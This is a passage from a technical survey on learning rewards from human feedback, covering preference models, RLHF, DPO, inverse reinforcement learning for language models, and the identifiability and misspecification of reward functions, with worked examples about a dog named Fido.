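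Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return, R(σ) + V(s_end), where V is the person's own estimate, correct or not, of what will follow. The learner fits R and V to the comparisons as two separate functions. In the treasure example, the person's mistake gives the left edge a high V, but R still rewards only the treasure. They prove that R then ranks complete futures as she would, provided that she imagines how each clip would continue and prefers the one that begins the future she would rather have. It also works for someone who judges by summed reward alone. Because the method fits V freely instead of computing it from R, the loss again contains no policy.

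Other researchers question which policy the person has in mind. Suppose a clip shows a dog taking the path from the gate. This was the best action, so the regret is 0 under Knox and colleagues' definition, even if this particular dog always turns back at the porch and never gets home. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that regret should compare the best possible value with what the dog in the clip would actually go on to achieve:

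regret(s,a) = V*(s) − Q^π(s,a)

where π is the policy that produced the clip. For the dog that always turns back, Q^π is 0 and the regret is 1. The learner therefore has to know which policy each clip came from. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the same definition to steps in a language model's reasoning, where people judge an unfinished argument partly by where they expect it to lead.

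*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) drops the optimal policy. In its model, a person scores a clip by adding up the rewards before the last step, then adding what she expects the policy she is watching to earn from that step onwards. She only has to extrapolate from what she has seen. The clip on the path scores 0 for the dog that turns back and 1 for a dog that will go on into the house.

### Changing how people answer

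A designer can try to get people to answer as the model assumes, instead of looking for a better model of people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret next to it. Others learned how to calculate one of these quantities before they started. For a third group, only the wording of the question changed. Those meant to judge by summed reward were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and those meant to judge by regret were asked which reflected "better decision-making". The control group was asked which path they preferred.

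| Intervention | Intended model | People (intervention, control) | Did answers move towards the model? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Summed reward | 39, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43, 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10, 10 | Yes | Yes |
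| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | No | Yes |
| Different question | Summed reward | 9, 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Different question | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the numbers had a clear effect, but a designer can do this only if the reward function is already known. Training is more practical, but the effect of training people to calculate regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because calculating regret is tiring. Participants trained this way reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards.

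In the new game, the regret model fitted the choices of people with no special training better than the summed-reward model fitted the choices of people trained to use it. This supports the original finding in a second game, but each group had only ten people, and the evidence is not independent because several of the researchers had worked on the original study. In both studies, participants had learned the exact value of every object before they compared anything, unlike most people who give feedback to a robot or a chatbot.

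The last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Asking people which path they would "prefer to start with" was supposed to make them consider where the van ended up, including by chance, but it moved their answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately collect both judgments about outcomes, such as that winning the lottery is better than losing, and judgments about decisions, such as that the ticket wasn't worth buying.

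## Explicit and implicit rewards in language-model training

A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every answer it could write. Developers adjust that policy with example answers, comparisons between answers, or both. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a student asking how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The example answer apologises and offers a new deadline. In the comparison, a person prefers this answer to "Just say you were busy and didn't have time."

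Most of the methods below treat a whole answer as one action with a single reward. The model has no later steps in which to collect the same reward again, so the positive reward cycles that kept dogs and robots from finishing their tasks can't occur. But it still matters whether training fits a reward or a policy.

### From a reward to a policy

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward R(x,y) for an answer y to a prompt x. It then looks for the policy with the highest value of

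E_π[R(x,y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E_π means the average over the policy's own answers, and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The number τ sets the penalty for moving. The best policy is

π_R(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

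where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a softmax in which 1/τ replaces β and the answers start from their reference probabilities instead of starting equal. No policy can do better, because the objective equals τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π_R), and a KL divergence is never negative.

Suppose the reference model gives the student the polite reply 20% of the time, the curt one 40%, and something else 40%. The polite reply has a reward of 1, and all other replies have a reward of 0. The best policy gives the polite reply 65% of the time when τ = 0.5, but only 29% of the time when τ = 2.

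### Four losses

The formula for π_R connects four common training losses. The table leaves out the prompt to save space. σ is the logistic function, y_w is the answer the person preferred in a comparison, and y_l is the other answer.

| Method | Data | What training adjusts | Loss for one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstration y | Policy | −log π(y) |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstration y | Reward | −log π_R(y) |
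| Bradley-Terry reward model | y_w preferred to y_l | Reward | −log σ(R(y_w) − R(y_l)) |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | y_w preferred to y_l | Policy | −log σ(τ log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − τ log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)]) |

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning for text. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the policy-likelihood objective, with π_R as the policy that the reward induces.

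The two losses for demonstrations can lead to the same policy. Suppose six of ten demonstrations are polite, one is curt and three are neither. Fine-tuning moves the model to 60%, 10% and 30%. IRL reaches the same policy with rewards of τ log(0.6/0.2), τ log(0.1/0.4) and τ log(0.3/0.4), or 1.10τ, −1.39τ and −0.29τ. So if each answer's reward can take any value, IRL adds nothing to imitation, just as log π was a valid but uninformative reward for a cloned policy. IRL can add something if the reward has to generalise, for example because it scores politeness the same way for every prompt.

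Zeng and colleagues expect IRL to generalise better than fine-tuning. A model trained only to imitate may make a small mistake, then make a bigger one because the text it is continuing is now unlike any demonstration. In older theory, the resulting drop in performance grows with the square of the task's length. However, Zeng and colleagues also cite newer work in which imitation gets no worse on long tasks, provided that training minimises the loss exactly. Nobody can guarantee that for a neural network, so theory alone doesn't establish whether IRL generalises better.

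### Demonstrations as a contest

To compute the IRL loss, the learner needs log Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. Zeng and colleagues avoid this sum by rewriting the problem. Multiplying the log-likelihood of a demonstration by τ gives

τ log π_R(y|x) = τ log π_ref(y|x) + R(x,y) − τ log Z(x)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the reward. The last is the highest value any policy can reach on the RLHF objective. Maximising the likelihood is therefore the same as solving

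max over R, min over π, of E[ R(x,y) − R(x,y′) ] + τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a demonstration and y′ is an answer from the current policy. The reward tries to separate the demonstrations from the model's answers, while the policy tries to earn as much reward as the demonstrations without straying far from the reference. Training alternates between the two. The reward step is the familiar one of raising the reward of what the expert did and lowering that of what the policy did.

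In practice, the difference R(x,y) − R(x,y′) could grow without limit before the policy adjusts to the new reward. Zeng and colleagues therefore apply −log σ to it. This turns the reward step into Bradley-Terry training in which the demonstration is always preferred to the model's own answer, so the practical algorithm only approximates the likelihood objective.

They tested it on Mistral-7B, an open model already trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, a large set of dialogues called UltraChat. The baseline was SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which builds the same pairs but trains the policy on them with a DPO-style loss. The scores come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers are marked out of 10.

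| Model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting point | 5.37 | 5.37 |
| SPIN | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| IRL | 6.33 | 6.60 |

Fine-tuning evidently had not extracted all the useful information in the demonstrations. The advantage over SPIN is less certain, because the two had similar results after one round and something clearly went wrong with SPIN in the second.

### Reading a reward off a policy

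DPO starts from the same formula and solves it for the reward:

R(x,y) = τ log( π_R(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + τ log Z(x)

The unknown Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l). Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss, which contains only probabilities that the model can compute. Training uses only the stored comparisons, so developers don't need a reward model or newly sampled answers. The quantity τ log(π/π_ref) is the model's implicit reward.

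Suppose training raises the probability of the polite reply from 20% to 30% and lowers that of the curt one from 40% to 20%. The polite reply is now 1.5 times as likely as before and the curt one half as likely, so the odds of the polite reply over the curt one have tripled. With τ = 1, the implicit reward predicts that a person will prefer the polite reply with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. With τ = 0.1, the same change gives only 53%, and the odds would have to grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to reach 75%. A small τ therefore lets the policy move further, as in RLHF.

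Dividing by the reference probabilities also changes the predicted preferences. The reference model writes the curt reply twice as often as the polite one, but its implicit reward is zero for both, so DPO predicts that a person will pick each half the time. Zeng and colleagues also consider a model in which the person chooses between two answers in proportion to their probabilities under the policy π_R. With equal rewards, that person would pick the polite reply a third of the time. The two models agree if the reference model gives all answers equal probability. DPO's assumption seems more sensible here, because how often the reference model writes a reply is no evidence of how much people like it.

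For any reward R, the DPO loss of the policy π_R equals the Bradley-Terry loss of R. DPO and RLHF therefore use the same measure of how well a given reward and its policy explain the comparisons. They can still produce different policies, because DPO drops the requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward.

### An answer that nobody has compared

Zeng and colleagues show the effect in an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never gives y₃. The data consist of one comparison, in which a person preferred y₁ to y₂. The table shows the DPO loss, with τ = 1, for the reference model and two other policies.

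| Policy | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 |
| Mostly the preferred answer | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.105 |
| Mostly the unseen answer | 10% | 0.01% | 89.99% | 0.001 |

The loss depends only on the odds between y₁ and y₂. It approaches zero as the share of y₂ does, however the remaining probability is split between y₁ and y₃, as long as y₁ gets some. The loss can therefore be lower for a model that gives y₃ nearly all the time than for one that gives the preferred answer, y₁, 90% of the time. In RLHF, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of y₃, which is zero, by an exponential, so y₃ stays at zero and y₁ gets all the probability as the share of y₂ approaches zero.

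The example exaggerates the difference, because a real language model gives almost no text a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference gives y₃ a probability of 0.1%. A reward model trained without any judgments of y₃ has to extrapolate its score, and if that score is 10τ higher than the score of y₁, RLHF will produce y₃ about 98% of the time. The DPO loss does not push towards y₃. If every answer had its own adjustable score in a softmax, the comparison would raise the score of y₁, lower that of y₂ and leave that of y₃ unchanged. In a neural network, y₃ can gain only because answers share parameters.

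Zeng and colleagues nevertheless conclude, as of October 2026, that DPO is unsuitable when the comparisons cover few of the possible answers, and that getting the best performance from a model seems to require reinforcement learning. DPO uses less memory than reinforcement learning and is simpler to run, and developers can reduce the coverage problem by collecting new comparisons on the model's current answers. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the learned reward with a program that checks the solution.

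The direct evidence that Zeng and colleagues give for this conclusion comes from an older comparison, published by Xu and colleagues in 2024. GPT-4 judged answers from models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. It preferred the RLHF model's answers in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties.

### How many comparisons each method needs

Another result from that period is theoretical. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, asked how far each method falls short of the best possible reward after n comparisons. They assumed a reward that is a weighted sum of d_R features and a policy that is a softmax over a weighted sum of d_P features. Apart from constants and a cost of staying near the reference, the shortfalls are

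RLHF: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (τn)

A larger τ shrinks DPO's shortfall but increases the reward lost by staying near the reference. Setting τ to √(d_P/n) balances the two and makes DPO's shortfall √(d_P/n). Which method has the smaller shortfall then depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. With 10 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 100,000 comparisons, the formulas give shortfalls of 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO. DPO would need a hundred times as many comparisons to reach 0.01.

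The ranking of RLHF and DPO can change if no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward. RLHF then has an error that more data can't remove, while DPO can reduce its corresponding error by adjusting τ. A designer who is confident about what the reward depends on has more reason to fit a reward model explicitly.

Language models don't satisfy these assumptions, but an explicit reward still tends to be simpler than the policy. The reward can be one weighted sum of the model's internal features, whereas the policy needs a set of weights for every token in its vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens.

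### The same model as two different judges

DPO's implicit reward can be used to score answers, as a separate reward model would. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They trained both kinds of reward from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's representation of the complete answer. The implicit reward was τ log(π/π_ref).

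In a simple test, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that agree with a statement to answers that disagree, using four answers of each type. Both rewards ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit reward stayed perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The implicit reward had in effect learned the opposite preference for the new wordings.

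This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising some lowers others. At points typical of an agreeing answer, training makes the chosen words more likely and other words that would fit there less likely. At points typical of a disagreeing answer, it makes the rejected words less likely and their alternatives more likely. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of a good answer and raise that of a paraphrase of a bad one. An explicit reward, by contrast, changes similarly for answers with similar internal representations, which mostly reflect meaning.

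Razin and colleagues then used ordinary training data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each reward ranked two answers correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
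| Mathematics | New examples from the same data set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another data set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did much worse than the explicit reward when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. But it did ten points better when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues do not explain. The title of their paper is therefore too broad for one of the six rows of results, and in another row both rewards were close to chance.

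They also tested a popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model has to be able to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%, although the model with the implicit reward never wrote a correct route.

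This is possible because the implicit reward measures a change in probability. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a billion to one in ten million, the route's implicit reward rises by τ log 100, or 4.6τ, but the model will still almost never produce it.

### Pooling demonstrations and comparisons

RLHF normally uses demonstrations to train the reference policy and comparisons to train the reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit one reward to both. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), maximises

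w Σ log π_R(y|x) + Σ log σ(R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l))

The first sum is over demonstrations, the second is over comparisons, and w sets their relative weight. The gradient is the sum of the IRL gradient and the Bradley-Terry gradient, so training alternates between improving the policy and updating the reward, as it does with demonstrations alone.

Li and colleagues explain the benefit with an example in which two answers are equally good. Each answer appears in 50 of 100 demonstrations, but six of ten comparisons happen to favour the first. RLHF gives the first answer a probability of 60%, because its policy multiplies the odds from the two stages regardless of how much data each stage had. Joint training pools the counts and gives 56/110, or 51%.

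When the two sources agree, multiplying the odds also produces a stronger preference than either source shows. If both favor the first answer 60% of the time, RLHF gives it 69% of the time, while joint training stays at 60%. Pooling the data, as joint training does, is right if demonstrations and comparisons are two samples of the same choices. But if the demonstrations show only what is acceptable and the comparisons show how to improve on it, a developer may want the policy to go beyond both.

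The 2024 experiments used models that were small even then. A model with a billion parameters was trained on 10,000 demonstrations and a varying number of comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data. A separate reward model scored its answers.

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Joint training | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Joint training gained little from the additional comparisons, which fits the idea that demonstrations can make up for a shortage of comparisons. With Mistral-7B, joint training averaged 64.8% on six standard benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for DPO and 59.5% for the starting model. A simplified version that adds a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, without an explicit reward, reached 64.3%. Most of the improvement over DPO on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from using both demonstrations and comparisons,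 not from the explicit reward.

Li and colleagues also tested the rewards themselves on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. DPO's implicit reward ranked 51.2% of the pairs correctly, a Bradley-Terry model 71.2% and the joint reward 72.6%. The joint reward's gain over the Bradley-Terry model came almost entirely from reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%.

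### A reward that a person can read

Demonstrations alone can also produce a reward simple enough to inspect. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes one such method, PARED, which reduces each answer to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five numbers for the answer's topics, and its length. A discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is log D, where D is the probability the discriminator gives that an answer is a demonstration.

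PARED is related to the likelihood objective but uses a different loss. Both raise the reward of demonstrations relative to the model's own answers. However, an ideal discriminator measures only how the demonstrations and the model's answers currently differ. Suppose 30% of demonstrations and 10% of the model's answers suggest talking to a trusted adult. For these answers, D is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. Once the model also makes the suggestion 30% of the time, D falls to 0.5 for all answers, and those with the suggestion no longer get a higher reward. A likelihood-based reward would instead settle 1.35τ higher for these answers than for the rest, the gap needed to keep the model at 30% when the reference is at 10%.

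Wiliński and colleagues tested whether a model could adapt its answers to adults or to children. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations for prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, and the learner was Qwen2.5-3B. Another language model judged the results. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original, excluding ties.

| Training | From the original model | After fine-tuning on the demonstrations |
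|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED improved on fine-tuning here rather than replacing it. Maximising the two scores made the fine-tuned model worse, so learning from the demonstrations how much of each quality to aim for helped in this case. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED reached 64.6% when it started from the original model and 65.5% when it started from the fine-tuned one, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone.

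The results differed for another model, Gemma 3-4B. After fine-tuning, PARED reached 61.8%, but simply maximising the scores reached 75.9%. On a different set of prompts, with demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED did better starting from the original Qwen model (71.7%) than after fine-tuning (66.6%), and fine-tuning alone reached 56.1%. PARED beat fine-tuning alone in several settings, but no starting point or reward was best in all of them.

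Being able to read the reward helped the researchers explain a failure. When they trained the discriminator once and then left it unchanged, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, and the win rate was only 58.1%. The discriminator's weights favoured longer answers for both adults and children, so the model could raise its reward by writing more. Retraining the discriminator on the model's recent answers kept them at around 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table. Removing length from the eight numbers worked almost as well, giving a win rate of 83.7% with an unchanged discriminator.

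Despite the paper's title, language models, not humans, wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers. The results show that a model can extract a useful reward from another model's examples, but the judge may share some of that model's preferences.

### Ratings or comparisons

Developers can also fit an explicit reward to ratings with least squares, which is direct reward regression applied to whole answers. A fair test against Bradley-Terry needs both ratings and preferences for the same answers, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, then chose one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. After removing cases where annotators disagreed too much or had no clear favourite overall, the researchers had 7,118 pairs.

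All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The scores are from RewardBench, averaged over its four categories.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, using only which answer won | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, requiring a larger gap for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, giving stronger preferences more weight | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

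Regression beat plain Bradley-Terry even though RewardBench only tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. But most of the difference disappeared when Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. The remaining 0.3 points are well within sampling error for a test with 2,985 pairs. So the advantage of ratings here seems to be that they record how much better one answer is than the other.

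Comparisons also contain information that ratings miss. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on a favourite in 45.5% of cases. This may be why training on both worked best. A further adjustment brought the combined model's score to 94.1. The difference in ratings and the strength of preference were closely correlated (0.90), but the correlation might have been weaker if the same people hadn't rated the answers just before comparing them.

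A reward model can also learn from comparisons without the Bradley-Terry loss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports tests on two data sets, with a reward model in place of human annotators. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict from a single answer whether it had won its comparison, generally produced better rewards than a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Comparing answers to different prompts also worked better than comparing answers to the same prompt. An explicit reward model can learn directly from pairs that span two prompts, but the DPO loss can't use them because Z(x) differs between prompts and no longer cancels.

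## What feedback can determine, and what a wrong model of the teacher does

Even unlimited feedback from a teacher who behaves exactly as the learner assumes may fit more than one reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible given each common kind of feedback.

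### Two owners who behave alike

Choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for every state, with Φ = 0 wherever the task ends. Potential-based shaping changes the reward to

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner gains γΦ(s′) on its way into a state and loses Φ(s′) one step later, when rewards count γ times as much. These amounts cancel, so only the potential of the first state remains:

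Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the probabilities of a softmax don't change.

Suppose Fido's owner has the usual reward function, and a second owner's differs from it by a potential of −4 on the porch and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.5:

| State | Action | First owner's reward | Second owner's reward | First owner's Q | Second owner's Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
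| Porch | Go in | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Porch | Turn back | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Flowerbed | Step out | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | Take the path | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | Cross the flowerbed | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both owners prefer going in over turning back by 1.5, and the path over the flowerbed by 1. So Fido could not learn which owner he has from any number of demonstrations in this garden.

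Now someone puts a low barrier at the top of the porch steps, so that turning back leaves Fido on the porch. The first owner still wants him to go in. The second now wants him to keep turning, because each turn on the spot is worth 4, so turning forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8, while going in is worth 6. Fido could not have predicted this difference between the owners from anything he saw earlier.

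Skalse and colleagues prove that a softmax policy determines the reward up to potential-based shaping, provided that the learner knows β and the reward depends only on the state and action. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. Fido can serve one person without knowing the scale, because it doesn't change which plan is best, but he needs it to weigh her wishes against somebody else's.

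*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the same result for policies based on soft values, and credits it to 2002 work in econometrics and later work in machine learning. An assumption like the one used to recover the owner's reward from a cloned policy would help here too. If Fido knew that turning back was worth nothing in itself, he could rule out the second owner.

### What comparisons and ratings add

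The next table summarises what remains undetermined even with unlimited data, for rewards that depend only on the state and action. It leaves out states and actions that the data can never include.

| Feedback | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Softmax choices, β known | Potential-based shaping |
| Softmax choices, β unknown | Shaping and scale |
| Perfect choices | Any reward with the same best actions |
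| Bradley-Terry comparisons of complete walks, β known | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of clips of any length, β known | Nothing |
| Exact reward values for single steps | Nothing |

Comparing complete walks wouldn't distinguish the two owners. The walk along the path is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the first and −2 + 0.5 × 6 = 1 to the second. Comparing a short clip of Fido setting off along the path with one of Fido going in would distinguish them. If both owners judge by summed reward with β = 1, the first owner prefers the clip of Fido going in 88% of the time, and the second owner does so 99.97% of the time.

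The proof that clips of any length leave nothing open uses an odd comparison, between a single step and an empty clip. If P is the probability that the person prefers the step, then

R(s,a) = (1/β) log( P / (1 − P) )

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length. Comparing a clip with nothing could reveal the constant, but few designers would ask anyone to do that. Because the constant is undetermined, a learner that mistakes advantage for reward can end up walking in circles. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the regret model has better identifiability properties than the summed-reward model. One reason is that shaping doesn't change any action's regret. Comparisons by regret therefore leave the same ambiguity as softmax choices, and this ambiguity is harmless until the environment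 changes.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does, because perfect comparisons reveal only a ranking. Suppose Fido learns that his owner ranks the house above the porch and the porch above the pond. He can stay on the porch or try a jump that lands him in the house half the time and in the pond half the time. If the three places are worth 2, 1 and −0.5, the jump is worth 0.75 and he should stay. If the porch is worth only 0.5, he should jump, though the ranking is the same. If the owner's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, she confuses options more often when their values are close, so her error rates reveal how far apart the values are. A perfect judge's comparisons would also reveal this if they were between gambles instead of certain outcomes, except for the overall scale and the shaping that complete walks leave undetermined.

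Direct reward regression looks best by this measure because, with enough ratings of an action, the fitted value converges to the average feedback for that action, and the learner doesn't need to know β, γ or how the world works. That average equals the reward only if the teacher's feedback measures reward. In the corridor with cells A and B, regression recovered the teacher's praise perfectly, but the learner never finished.

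A different teacher model can turn the same numbers into a different reward. Suppose that feedback measures the value of an action, as Knox and Stone suspected. The learner can then subtract the part of the value that comes later:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

If the owner gives 1 for setting off along the path and 2 for going in, the reward for setting off works out to 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, which is right, whereas regression would have put it at 1.

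### Watching the teacher in another garden

Combining two kinds of feedback narrows the set of possible reward functions if each rules out some that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, and suggest collecting data in several environments. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer, even if it remains partly undetermined, when the environments behave differently enough that their transition matrices are linearly independent.

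Fido could tell the two owners apart from very little evidence. Once the barrier is up, a softmax with β = 1 gives the first owner a 73% chance of going in from the porch and the second a 12% chance. In one observation, Fido is about six times as likely to see her go in if she is the first owner.

### Which mistakes about the teacher are harmless

So far the learner has had the right model of the teacher. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far the teacher can depart from that model before the learner infers the wrong reward. They used two standards for judging the learned reward. The looser requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

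| The learner assumes | Harmless under the looser standard | Harmless under the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choices | Any person who takes the best action most often and never rules any action out | A wrong β |
| Perfect choices | Nothing | Nothing |
| Maximum causal entropy | Has no simple description | A wrong entropy weight, which plays the part of β |

An owner might make the wrong choice one time in ten, however much is at stake. No single softmax describes her choices in every garden. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that going in beats turning back by log 9, or about 2.2, and that the path beats the flowerbed by the same amount. The true gaps are 1.5 and 1. Fido would still come home along the path and go in, but he would believe that turning back at the porch is no worse than crossing the flowerbed.

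The guarantee no longer holds if the most frequent action isn't the best one. If an owner is late six mornings in ten, and each time cuts through the flowerbed and regrets it, Fido will conclude that she likes the shortcut.

A wrong discount factor or transition function fails both standards for all three models. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, and left the question for later.

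### How small errors become large ones

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a less reassuring answer in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing the effects of shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and around 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

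The two owners show why. They behave identically if both discount by 0.5, so if Fido wrongly assumes that his owner discounts by 0.9, he infers the same reward from either one. But at γ = 0.9, he should go in under the first owner's reward and walk back and forth between the porch and the gate under the second's, where walking is worth about 11.6 and going in is worth 6. The reward Fido infers is therefore wrong for at least one owner.

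The smaller the error in γ, the more extreme the second owner's rewards have to be. If Fido assumes 0.9, a potential below about −1.1 on the porch is enough to produce the endless walk. If he assumes 0.51, the potential has to be below about −290, which makes turning back worth 290 and setting off along the path −145. A learner that considers only moderate rewards would never consider such an owner. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates could avoid some of these results, though the true reward has to remain among them. They also note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 is optimistic.

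Errors about the transition function have a similar effect when the reward can depend on where an action leads. In one of their examples, a person walks on a slippery grid. Trying to go right takes her right, up-right or down-right, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for any move with a rightward part and −1 for any move with a leftward part. Another gives −1 for straight right, 1 for straight left, 2 for the rightward diagonals and −2 for the leftward ones. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. On firm ground there are no diagonal moves, so the second function rewards going left, while the first still rewards going right. A learner that mistakes the slippery grid for firm ground therefore can't tell whether she wants to go right or left.

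Skalse and Abate also prove that, in any model where the policy varies smoothly with the reward, a tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. With β = 1, an owner for whom the path is better by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one for whom it is worse by 0.01 takes it 49.75% of the time. The distance between their reward functions is 1, the maximum. However, this distance ignores scale, and an owner this close to indifference would lose very little if Fido got her preference backwards.

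#### When better models do give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although their first result is negative. They show that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, there is always a possible person who behaves almost as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is far off. They construct this person by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. Such a person would be implausible, because she would be especially likely to steer at, for example, 12.31 degrees but not at 12.32.

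They then rule such people out by assuming that the log-probability of each action curves downwards, by at least a constant c, as the reward's parameters θ vary. The average squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (average KL divergence between the person's policy and the model's)

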